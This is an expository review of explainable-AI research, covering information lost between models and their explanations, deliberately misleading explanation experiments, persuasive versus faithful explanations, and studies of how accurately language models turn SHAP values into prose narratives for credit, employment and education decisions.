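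Access to the model is more clearly connected to which faults users can discover. Anderson and colleagues' participants could find that the agent gave too much weight to the risk of hitting its friends because the bars displayed it. The Berkeley bird explainer would probably not report a comparable fault, because it learned its sentences from people who described birds without knowing anything about the classifier. If the classifier identified a gull by the sea in the background, the explainer would probably still mention the bird's white head. Rutgers's method could expose this problem without looking inside the network, provided the data included a crow on a beach.

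## How information is lost between model and reader: the criticism of 2017–2022

The DARPA studies did not isolate the effect of the information available to the second stage. Information theory gives part of the answer by showing that a translator working only from the raw explanation cannot convey more about the model than that explanation contains. Between 2017 and 2022, critics showed that raw explanations can omit much about the model and can also include things the model never used.

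### The data-processing inequality

Let $M$ be the model, $E$ the raw explanation and $P$ the explanation that the interface presents. An applicant does not know which of many possible models a bank uses. The entropy $H(M)$ measures this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. $H(M\mid E)$ is the average uncertainty that remains after somebody has seen $E$, and the mutual information is the difference:

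$$I(M;E) = H(M) - H(M\mid E)$$

If the bank is equally likely to use any of four models, the uncertainty is 2 bits. A raw explanation that narrows the four down to two provides 1 bit of information.

The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(M;P) \le I(M;E)$$

whenever the interface produces $P$ from $E$ alone. The interface may also draw on chance or on general knowledge, such as what a current account is, as long as neither reveals anything more about which model the bank uses. The proof in UMass' *Lecture 7* (2016), notes from a course on information theory, splits the information that $E$ and $P$ jointly give about $M$ in two ways:

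$$I(M;E,P) = I(M;E) + I(M;P\mid E) = I(M;P) + I(M;E\mid P)$$

The term $I(M;P\mid E)$ is what $P$ adds for someone who already has $E$. Since $P$ comes from $E$ alone, it adds nothing, and the term is zero. That leaves

$$I(M;E) = I(M;P) + I(M;E\mid P)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so $I(M;P)$ cannot exceed $I(M;E)$. This term also measures the information the translator loses, which is what a reader of the letter could still learn about the model from the raw scores. In the example with four models, no letter can carry more than 1 bit of information about the model, however well the translator writes.

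### Limits of the inequality

The bound holds only while the interface has no other access to the model. If a user asks what would happen with a shorter loan and the software runs the model again, the answer depends on $M$ directly and can contain information that $E$ lacked. DARPA wanted interfaces to let users request more detail. The bound still applies to these requests unless the software runs the model again, so it covers a menu that only reveals more rows of a stored table.

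Mutual information also takes no account of what the reader can manage. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, point out that an encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the decrypted one, according to the standard definition. That is true only for an observer with unlimited computing power. They therefore restrict the observer to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods and define usable information as

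$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average error, on a logarithmic scale, that the observer can reach when predicting $Y$, first without $X$ and then with it. Decryption increases the difference between these two errors. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

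Xu and colleagues were mainly interested in machine learning, but their idea of a limited observer also fits a reader with only a minute to spare. A translation can lose information and still leave such a reader better informed, since a doctor may learn nothing from forty pages of rule trace but a good deal from one sentence based on them.

Mutual information also does not measure whether a translation is true. A translator that reversed the sign of every score would lose no information, because anyone who knew about the reversal could undo it, but readers unaware of the reversal would believe the opposite of what the scores meant.

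### Two models with the same scores

The first stage can lose information that matters a great deal to the reader. A lender might give applicants risk points for missed payments ($x_1$) and recent changes of address ($x_2$). One model adds the two numbers, and another multiplies them and doubles the result. An applicant has one of each.

| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $x_1 + x_2$ | $2 \cdot x_1 \cdot x_2$ |
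|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the baseline | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1), the applicant | 2 | 2 |

To calculate Shapley values here, the software sets a missing feature to its baseline value of 0. Averaged over the two orders in which the features can be added, the missed payment's effect is ½(1 − 0) + ½(2 − 1) = 1 in the first model and ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 1 in the second. Both models treat the features symmetrically, so the change of address also gets 1 in each.

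An applicant who clears the missed payment moves to (0, 1), where the adding model still gives 1 point and the multiplying model gives 0. The applicant cannot tell from the scores which will happen. If these are the only two models the lender might use, the scores carry 0 bits of information about which one it is, and so does any letter, chart or conversation that an interface produces from them. Another applicant's scores could distinguish the models, but applicants normally see only their own. For example, with two missed payments and one change of address, the Shapley values are 2 and 1 under the adding model and 2 and 2 under the multiplying model.

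In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general result. It applies to SHAP and any other method that has local accuracy and, when features don't interact, gives each feature the score it would get by itself. Among models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, many pairs have the same scores for a given input but respond completely differently when a feature changes. Someone using only the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the prediction is therefore not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

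A score of zero does not mean that changing the feature would have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded that changing the rules for admitting patients would have no effect, because the rules' Shapley values were close to zero. The theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to simple linear models, but they also found that the methods failed on average in experiments with eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what the user wants to know and then running the model many times on altered inputs. That kind of access removes the bound on the interface.

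Another remedy is to put more into the raw explanation. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes scores for groups of features as well as for single ones. In the lender's case, a full set of these scores distinguishes the two models. The adding model gets 1 for each feature and 0 for the interaction, while the multiplying model gets 0 for each feature and 2 for the interaction. But six features have 15 pairs and 63 possible groups in all, so the translator has far more to select from and explain. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) instead calculate how much the ordinary scores leave out, to warn people who might read too much into them. For a language model with a large vocabulary, an exact calculation takes too much computation, according to *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2024).

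### Omission, distortion, addition and lost scope

Lost information is only part of the problem. An explanation can fail its reader in four ways, at either stage, and each kind of failure needs a different check.

An explanation can omit something that affected the decision. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants would be safe to release on bail, then generated an explanation of it that mentioned neither.

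In **distortion**, the explanation misrepresents how the model used a feature. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants in the United States for their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. A linear model fits a curved relationship with age imperfectly, and a feature correlated with age, such as race, can then seem to have an effect because it accounts for some of the error. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Outsiders cannot check because the program is proprietary.

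**Addition** means citing something the model never used. Lakkaraju and Bastani's explanation cited earlier jail terms and missed court dates, which their model did not use. Comparing the translation with the raw explanation will expose anything the translator added. Here the addition was already in the raw explanation, so only a comparison with the model could have exposed it.

**Lost uncertainty and scope** makes a limited finding look definite or general. SHAP software often estimates its scores from samples. If the scores of 15 and 12 points in the invented loan decision could each be off by 4, the third reason in the letter might be there by chance, and the applicant could not tell. Scope is lost when a reader assumes that a rule for similar applicants holds for everyone. Rudin describes a related gap in the use of COMPAS, whose score does not account for the seriousness of the current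 crime. Judges are supposed to combine the score with the seriousness of the crime themselves, but many may not know that the score omits it.

### An experiment with misleading explanations

Lakkaraju and Bastani studied whether such faults would change experts' decisions. They used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the US, each with 37 features. First they asked 47 law students which features a model should and should not use. The students clearly favored excluding race and gender, and the features they most wanted it to use were prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court.

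The researchers then built a model that did the reverse. It consisted of readable if-then rules, so they could show it to some participants directly. It was right about 83% of the time. They also generated three sets of rules that imitated its predictions using different features. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model or one of the imitations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

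| What participants saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Agreement with the model | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Absent | 100% | 9.1% |
| First imitation | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Second imitation | Absent | Absent | 97.3% | 70% |
| Third imitation | Absent | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Omitting race and gender produced most of the increase in trust, raising it from about one in ten participants to at least seven in ten. Participants' written reasons also mostly concerned those two features. Adding the jail terms and missed court dates raised trust further, from 70% to 88%, but each group had only about ten people, so the difference is one or two people. All the participants had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

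All three imitations agreed with the model at least 97% of the time, so measuring agreement would not have revealed the problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation that always agrees with the model can misstate which features the model uses. For example, if all members of one ethnic group live in one district and nobody else lives there, a model that uses ethnicity and an explanation that cites the district will agree about every resident.

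The experiment shows what a dishonest designer could achieve, because the software searched for explanations that would please the students. It does not show how often ordinary explanations mislead, and the students judged a model on a screen without deciding any cases. Bilodeau and colleagues later showed that SHAP can leave two very different models indistinguishable even when everyone involved is trying to be accurate.

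Lakkaraju and Bastani also gave the six remaining students an interactive tool that let them ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result fits the limit on the inequality, because these students could ask for information that the fixed explanations had left out.

### Must an explanation be wrong?

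Rudin's objection applies to any explanation that is simpler than the model. If such an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the reader does not know which. Developers must also look for faults in both the model and the explanation. Rudin suggests calling these explanations "summaries of predictions", because they describe patterns in the model's outputs and may have nothing to do with how the model produces them.

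Rao (2025) later turned part of this into a theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao measures a model's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that gives the same output for every input. If an explanation with a shorter program matched the model on every input, that program would also reproduce the model, so the model's shortest program would not be the shortest. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model on some inputs. The measure depends on what the model computes, not on its number of parameters, so a huge network that had learned a simple rule could still have a short, exact explanation.

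The theorem does not establish how many inputs are affected or whether anyone will encounter them. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for a limited range of inputs. An explanation of one loan decision, for example, has to be accurate for that applicant and similar ones. Such an explanation answers Rudin's objection only if the translator tells the reader which inputs it covers.

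Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to measure faithfulness by degree. They think it is unproductive to keep proving methods unfaithful by counterexample, and that researchers should instead establish the tasks and kinds of input for which a method is faithful enough to use.

In one of Rudin's own examples, an imperfect explanation would have been enough to reveal a model's flaw. A neural network for reading X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable", which appeared on images from mobile machines and was unrelated to the patient's anatomy. Rudin says that an interpretable model, or even an explanation of the black box, would have revealed this.

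### The disputed cost of interpretable models

Approximation matters more if there is an alternative to it. DARPA described a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. Comparing a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018, for example, would not prove that it is necessary.

Rudin's positive evidence comes mostly from tabular data with meaningful columns. When her team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. In data from Broward County, Florida, the three-rule model for predicting arrests performed about as well as COMPAS, which uses more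 than 130 factors. Long questionnaires also create more chances for error. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin grants that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, although parts of a vision network can be made more interpretable without losing accuracy. Interpretable models also take more expertise and computation to build, and companies can't easily charge for a model that fits on an index card. Rudin therefore proposes that regulators ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version of the proposal would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

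*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats the stronger proposal and predicts that it would almost eliminate black boxes from high-stakes decisions. This prediction holds only if Rudin is right about how often an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The evidence for such models is good in credit and criminal justice, where a few recorded facts provide most of the predictive value, but weak for raw text and images. Large language models have no interpretable counterpart of similar ability.

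### Whether readers' approval counts as evidence

When an explanation has to approximate a model, researchers often ask users whether the approximation is good. Herman (2017) warned in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that this rewards persuasive explanations over descriptive ones. A descriptive explanation is as faithful to the model as its format, such as a decision tree of a given depth, allows. A persuasive explanation gives up some of that faithfulness to suit the user's knowledge, preferences or expectations. Users tend to trust explanations that match their beliefs, so if researchers publish and copy the methods that users rate highest, the field may drift towards telling people what they expect to hear.

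Herman's remedy is a two-stage pipeline. Software first produces the most faithful explanation it can in the chosen format, and then a separate step adapts it to the user. For example, the first step might fit a decision tree 40 levels deep, and the second might cut everything below the tenth level. Researchers can test the first step automatically and save their user studies for the second. Because both trees exist, anyone can compare them and measure what the cut removed, which they can't do if a method produces only the short tree.

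On these definitions, even shortening an explanation counts as persuasion. Herman asks when it becomes unethical to adapt an explanation to persuade people better, but does not answer, and the paper contains no experiment. It does show why the two stages are worth keeping separate. Although the second stage can only lose information about the model, the separation lets people inspect that loss.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject testing faithfulness by readers' judgments or by comparison with what people consider the right answer or the right evidence. A faithful explanation of a model's mistake should show bad reasons, so it would score poorly against a human standard. By this rule, Park and colleagues at Berkeley were measuring plausibility when they compared heat maps with the areas people had marked. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation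 of a risk score for the model's real reasoning.

Automatic tests are not a simple substitute, because they rest on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse. One is that parts of the input contribute independently, which is false for the lender's model because it multiplies its inputs. Another is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This can fail in the town with the segregated district, where two models could make the same prediction for every resident while using different features.

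People can also provide evidence about an explanation without saying whether they like it. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a test in which participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. A merely pleasant explanation is less likely to lead to correct predictions than to high ratings, provided that it does not reveal the output.

Later studies support the warnings about approval. Participants in *HIVE* (2021), a set of tests for visual explanations, found 60% of the explanations for incorrect predictions convincing and preferred a model with explanations to one without. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) lists "persuasibility" as a separate criterion, so some researchers had adopted the distinction early. Practice has changed less. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of methods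 for describing the insides of language models, reports that researchers who involve people most commonly ask them to rate whether a description is correct and plausible.

### The defence that all explanation selects

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, reviewed research on explanation in philosophy and psychology in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). People rarely give the complete cause of an event. They choose one or two causes from many, usually to explain why one thing happened instead of another. An investigator who blames a house fire on a faulty heater leaves out the oxygen in the air, and nobody feels misled. On this view, a translator that selects causes is doing what every good explainer does, and critics who count every omission as a fault are asking for something readers don't want.

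Usable information gives this defence a mathematical form, because a short account can help a particular reader predict more even though it contains fewer bits. To apply the measure, a researcher would have to specify what readers can work out, which is harder to do for people than for algorithms.

The defence covers omission but not distortion or addition. It also works better for selection by relevance to the reader, as in Explainable Expert Systems, than for selection by size. It doesn't apply to the lender's two models, because nobody chose to leave out the interaction between the features, which was lost before the translation stage.

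Lakkaraju and Bastani's third imitation was also selective, leaving out race and gender, the two features that would have changed most participants' answers. By contrast, an explanation of a house fire can leave out oxygen because mentioning it would change nobody's mind. Selection is therefore defensible only if it keeps whatever would change the reader's decision, or at least lets the reader ask for it, as Swartout required of "white lies" in expert systems.

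### Making the decision depend on the explanation

Some researchers tried to prevent a gap between a system's decision and its explanation by making the system use the explanation to decide. *NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) did this for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is asleep" contradicts "A man is playing a guitar on stage".

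NILE first generates an explanation for each of three possible answers (follows, contradicts and neither). It uses three copies of the language model GPT-2, each trained on human explanations for one answer. Another network then scores the three explanations. NILE chooses the answer with the highest score and shows the user the explanation generated for it.

Kumar and Talukdar required all three explanations because of a flaw in an earlier system, which wrote a single explanation and then chose an answer from it. That system had to work out the right answer before it could explain it, and people tend to word explanations of contradictions differently from explanations of the other two answers. The second network could therefore predict the answer from the wording rather than the argument.

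In one version of NILE, the second network receives only the explanations. The data-processing inequality then limits the decision itself, because the network cannot use anything about the two sentences that the explanations leave out. The best system of this kind was 88.1% accurate, compared with 91.5% for a conventional system that decided first and explained afterwards. On sentences from a different collection, the gap was larger, at 61% against 79%.

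In the main version, the second network also receives the original sentences, which raises accuracy to about 91% but lets it answer without using the explanations. To test for this, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same answer but about other sentences. In one arrangement, accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. It should have fallen much further if the network was using the content of the explanations, so the network had been relying mainly on their form.

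Kumar and Talukdar then retrained the network with mismatched explanations as negative examples. When they repeated the test, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to the 33% expected from random guessing. The network's decision now depended on whether the explanation fitted the sentences. They acknowledge that the network may have learned other shortcuts they did not test for. Users can read the winning explanation, but the design does not show why any copy of GPT-2 wrote what it did.

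## Language models as translators of explanations, 2023–2026

In NILE, language models wrote the explanations that decided the answer. In most of the systems in this section, a separate model makes the prediction, a conventional algorithm produces the raw explanation, and the language model only translates that explanation. MYCIN's builders had to write a phrase for each of its 60 functions, whereas a language model can put a table into words without any preparation for the subject. But a language model also introduces assumptions about the world that a template does not contain, and these cause many of its errors.

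There are two main designs. In one, the language model receives feature attributions and writes an explanation narrative, a short prose account of one prediction. In the other, it reads a user's question, calls a tool that produces an explanation, and puts the result into words.

### Writing a narrative from attributions

SHAPstories, which Martens and four colleagues published in 2025, uses the first design. Van den Bulck and colleagues extended it in the pipeline that explained the German loan refusals. In that pipeline, software puts the top SHAP values and the applicant's details into a prompt, which also contains a description of the data, a short explanation of SHAP values, the predicted probability, and instructions on content and style. The language model then writes the narrative.

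The language model has no access to the predictive model or to the scores of features left off the shortlist. In Van den Bulck and colleagues' version, however, it receives the applicant's values for those features. Its input might show that someone wants to borrow 5,096 marks, nearly double the average for approved applicants, but not whether the amount counted for or against them. One of the resulting narratives nevertheless suggests asking for a smaller amount.

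Zeng and Zhu (2024), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models*, use a shorter prompt that lists feature names and SHAP values. Their example is a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The narrative attributes a passenger's high chance of survival to being a woman in first class, and adds that such passengers historically survived more often, which is not in the SHAP values. Zeng and Zhu write that their narratives keep the accuracy of the SHAP values, but they report no measurement of it.

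Explingo has two parts, a Narrator and a Grader, both built on GPT-4o. To set up the Narrator for a new subject, a user writes roughly three to five sample narratives, and the Narrator imitates their style. For house prices, one set of samples gives the effect of each feature in dollars, while another states only that a house is cheaper because it has less living space. The Narrator may also copy flaws in the samples. One sample about a school pupil justifies the prediction by claiming that male students tend to fail more often, which a SHAP value for one pupil does not show.

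The Grader is a separate prompt that receives both the attributions and the finished narrative. It gives 0 or 1 for accuracy and 0, 1 or 2 for completeness, and scores fluency by how closely the narrative matches the user's samples. A word count determines the conciseness score. The Grader scores each narrative five times and averages the results.

Zytek and colleagues checked the Grader's accuracy scores on 50 narratives, 16 of which contained errors. At first the Grader regularly missed errors in the direction of influence when the numbers were right, so they added an instruction about such errors to its prompt. If a narrative scores too low, they suggest showing the user an ordinary chart instead. The total score is a weighted sum of the Grader's four scores, so a threshold on the total alone could let through a fluent, concise narrative that is wrong.

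### Turning a question into a call to a tool

TalkToModel, which Slack and colleagues published in 2023, is a dialogue system that lets users ask follow-up questions about an explanation. The afternoon planner described earlier, which uses a language model to convert a parent's question into a formal query, has a similar design.

Yin, Lam and Watson (2026), in *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation*, apply the second design to controllers, programs that steer a machine according to its current state. One of their examples is a controller that balances a pendulum upright. A user might ask why it pushed left at a particular moment. The system then goes through these steps:

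1. A language-model agent works out what the user wants to know and selects an explanation algorithm. The explanation can cover a single state, similar states, a larger region or everything the controller might encounter.
2. Software samples states from the chosen range, runs the controller on each and records its action.
3. Software fits a set of if-then rules that imitate the controller, and calculates how much each measurement contributed to the action.
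4. The agent turns the rules and scores into a report and answers further questions.

The rules are fuzzy, meaning that a condition such as "the angle is large" can be partly true. Each rule has its own simple formula for the action, and the explanation's estimate of the action is a weighted average of the results:

$$\text{estimate} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_N f_N$$

Here $f_1$ is the action that the first rule's formula gives for the current state, and $w_1$ is that rule's weight, which depends on how well the state fits the rule's conditions. The weights add up to 1. If two rules have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and their formulas give forces of 10 and 5, the estimate is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 5 = 9$.

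To explain behaviour near one state, the software first fits the rules to nearby states and then adds some states from the whole range. It can also simulate the pendulum twice, once under the real controller and once under the rules, and adjust the rules to bring the two paths closer. Comparing paths checks whether small errors in the force add up as the pendulum moves, which comparing single actions would not show.

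In this design, the translator can get information missing from the first raw explanation, because each new request can run the controller again. But the agent still describes a set of rules that imitates the controller, and the imitation can be wrong.

The design also allows a new kind of mistake, in which the agent misreads the question and accurately answers a different one. For example, it might summarise the controller's general behaviour when the user wanted to know about one push. Comparing the report with the rules would not reveal this mistake.

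### How to score a narrative

Narratives are easier to check because each is written from a fixed table. Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens developed a scoring method in 2024, and later studies adapted it. A second language model extracts the rank, sign (direction of influence) and value that the narrative gives for each feature. Ordinary code then compares these entries with the table.

The same formula gives rank, sign and value accuracy:

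$$XA = \frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{j\,:\,x_j \text{ found}} \delta(x_j, x_j^*)$$

Here $x_j$ is the entry taken from the text for feature $j$, and $x_j^*$ is the correct entry. The function $\delta$ is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. There are $n$ features, and the text gives no entry for $m$ of them.

Suppose the invented lender's language model had written this about the applicant with the 48-month loan:

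> We declined your application mainly because you asked for a 48-month loan. Your current account holds only €50 and your repayment record is still fairly short, which also counted against you.

| Feature | Rank in table / text | Effect on risk in table / text | Value in table / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of loan | 1 / 1 | Raised / raised | 48 months / 48 months |
| Repayment record | 2 / 3 | Lowered / raised | 5 years, none missed / not given |
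| Current-account balance | 3 / 2 | Raised / raised | €150 / €50 |

The writer's single swap leaves only one of the three ranks right, so rank accuracy is 33%. Two of the three signs are right, so sign accuracy is 67%. The text gives two values and one is right, so value accuracy is 50%. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts a missing value as correct, which would raise value accuracy to 67%. Value accuracies from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

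The wrong sign is the most serious of these errors. Five years without a missed payment was the strongest point in the applicant's favour, but the narrative lists it as a reason for refusal. An applicant who believed this might spend another year improving a payment record that was already helping them.

The method does not score the reasons a narrative gives for a feature's effect. The extracting model records them, but He and Martens have no reliable way to grade them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had tried perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, but it did not work well on full narratives. The real narrative about the German loan applicant scored 100% on all three measures, even though its remark about a "limited financial cushion" was not in the SHAP values. Of the four faults described in the previous section, the scores mainly detect distortion,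 and a separate count of the features mentioned detects omission from the shortlist.

### How often five language models got it wrong

Van den Bulck and colleagues published the most detailed of these tests in November 2026. They used four datasets: German loan applications, a survey of employees in Saudi Arabia, records of Portuguese secondary-school students, and records of American law students. For each, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and selected 100 people with unfavourable predictions.

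The loan refusals follow directly from the predictions, while the other decisions are hypothetical. An employee who seemed likely to leave would lose a promotion, a school student who seemed likely to fail would have to take remedial classes, and a law applicant who seemed likely to fail the bar exam would be rejected. Five language models then used the top three SHAP values to write narratives about all 400 people. The table gives the models' average accuracy when the prompt included protected attributes such as sex and age. Prices are in dollars per million output tokens (words or parts of words).

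| Language model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 7.50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 4.00 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 0.75 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 0.30 |

The models usually copied the numbers correctly but made more mistakes about what the numbers meant. GPT-4o mini got the direction wrong for more than one in four features.

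Some of these models were out of date when Van den Bulck and colleagues ran the test in late October 2026. The version of GPT-4o mini dated from July 2024 and the version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025, both before GPT-5. Anthropic had also released models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6, including Claude Opus 5.5, which the researchers used to check their paper. The weakest results are therefore little evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform. They still matter to organisations that choose small models to save money, or to run them on their own computers and avoid sending applicants' data to another company.

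In 86% of sign errors, the model presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The two smallest models did this with 51–59% of favourable features, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the German data, 43% of the sign errors came from three values that sound bad but counted in the applicant's favour: no current account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described any of the three correctly.

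In the clearest example, the language model's explanations relied on a general assumption instead of the table. According to the SHAP values, having one to five years of work experience lowered the predicted likelihood that the Saudi employees would leave. GPT-4o mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that people with more experience tend to be more stable and committed, which may be true of employees in general.

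He and Martens found the same tendency in data on school students. In one case, a lack of family support had raised a student's predicted chance of passing, but according to the narrative it had lowered it. A reader would probably find the reversed version more convincing, but it hides a counterintuitive SHAP value that is worth investigating because it may point to a fault in the predictive model or its data.

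Other errors occurred when the table contained no reason for the decision. For 33% of the Portuguese students, all three top features lowered the predicted risk of failing. In these cases, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described some of the features as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that their records showed past difficulties.

Such cases probably arise from the decision rule. The researchers assigned remedial classes to any student with a predicted risk of 10% or more, so a student could be well below the average risk and still be over the limit. An honest narrative would make clear that the limit was low. The researchers included the limit in the prompt, but they also asked which features were most important to the prediction and why, which encourages the language model to blame particular features.

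### Differences between social groups

The predictive models did not use protected attributes, so these had no SHAP values. A language model might still write differently about men and women if it knew their sex, or if their other details differed. To separate these effects, Van den Bulck and colleagues generated narratives with prompts that included the person's real protected attributes, left them out, or changed one and kept everything else the same.

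They found 19 significant differences in faithfulness, all in the three cheaper models. Most were due to other differences between the people described. For example, 53% of the women in the Saudi data had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men, so GPT-4o mini's mistake about experience affected more women. The model gave the right direction for the most important feature in 37% of women's narratives and 70% of men's.

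The pattern was similar for age. When the researchers changed the prompt to present younger employees as older, accuracy on the top feature barely changed, from 34% to 32%. Narratives about employees who really were older had an accuracy of about 68%. The age label was therefore not the cause of the error, but some groups still get worse explanations than others.

Hiding the protected attributes did not solve this problem and sometimes made it worse. GPT-4o mini told some employees with outside job offers that they had received few, the most common value among employees with favourable predictions. It did this in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the protected attributes and in 20 when the prompt omitted them. Van den Bulck and colleagues do not explain why.

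The content of the narratives depended more on the protected attributes themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes assured law applicants that race and gender had played no part in the decision. It gave this assurance in 38% of narratives for non-white applicants and 12% for white ones. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, the rate for that group fell from 38% to 10%.

The assurance was true, but it took up space in a text limited to 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7% of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, and 28.0% when it did not. Those features came without SHAP values, so mentioning more of them does not necessarily improve an explanation.

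GPT-4o mini also mentioned students' health, although the prompt stated that the predictive model had not used it. Health appeared in 27.9% of narratives for students in poor health and 1.8% of the others. Nearly half of these mentions presented health as affecting the outcome, a clear case of addition.

Differences in tone were smaller. The researchers scored tone from −1 to 1 by counting positive and negative words. GPT-4.1's narratives averaged 0.37 for boys and 0.44 for girls, and relabelling the girls as boys lowered their average to 0.36. The word list was developed for product reviews, and nobody tested whether readers would notice such a difference.

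Altogether, Van den Bulck and colleagues report 34 significant differences in content and 6 in tone. Three of the content differences come from the same sentences about race and gender in the law narratives, which the researchers count once as mentions of race, once as mentions of gender and once as mentions of protected attributes in general.

Using either of the two most expensive models without the protected attributes removed all the significant differences between groups. With only 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences. It also used one prompt, generated each narrative once and tested only English. A model extracted the data from the narratives, and it was fully correct on 94 of the 100 that the researchers checked by hand. They also verified every significant difference separately.

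### What Article 86 requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies certain uses of AI in credit scoring, education and employment as high-risk. Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

According to Van den Bulck and colleagues, the article does not address whether explanations may differ between social groups. A company could test its predictive model and find no discrimination, yet still send women less accurate explanations because of the language model that wrote them. The researchers therefore recommend auditing the translation separately, using all three versions of the prompt.

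The requirement also shows why sign errors matter. A narrative that gives a favourable feature as a reason for refusal misstates one of the main elements of the decision, however clearly it is written, and the applicant may then contest the wrong thing.

### Agents that check the narrative

He and Martens built a system to find errors in the narrative before anyone reads it. In this system, several language-model agents exchange drafts and corrections. An evaluator extracts the ranks, signs and values from the narrative, and code compares them with the table. The evaluator then reports which features the narrative describes incorrectly, and a narrator rewrites the text. A critic can tell the narrator how to fix an error, for example by changing "raised" to "lowered". Another agent can suggest ways to improve the flow.

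They tested five combinations on 100 narratives from five datasets, with each narrative covering four features. The table shows how many narratives the evaluator judged unfaithful when all the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Agents in addition to the narrator and evaluator | At the start | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 6 | 3 |
| Critic using a language model | 30 | 13 | 9 |
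| Critic using fixed rules | 30 | 10 | 8 |
| Language-model critic and coherence agent | 30 | 20 | 28 |
| Rule-based critic and coherence agent | 30 | 22 | 25 |

The simplest combination reduced the number of unfaithful narratives by 90%. Its narrator still had the original table in its prompt, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually work out a correction from a bare report of an error. Some other models needed more help. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 14 narratives remained unfaithful without a critic and 5 with one. The rule-based critic did about as well overall as the language-model critic and costs less to run.

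The coherence agent undid much of the improvement. For example, it suggested putting all the favourable factors together, which reads better but changes the order of importance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0% in one of the two combinations that included this agent. With Mistral Medium 3.1, it fell from 89.7% to 74.8%. The agent had no access to the SHAP table, so it could not check whether its smoother sentences were accurate.

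The 90% figure probably overstates what ordinary users would gain. He and Martens generated four batches of starting narratives and used the least accurate, which left more to correct. The same language model served as both evaluator and scorer, so a narrative passed once it detected no more faults. They checked the remaining failures by hand, but not the much larger number of narratives that passed. For those, they relied on an earlier test in which the extracting model had never passed a faulty narrative.

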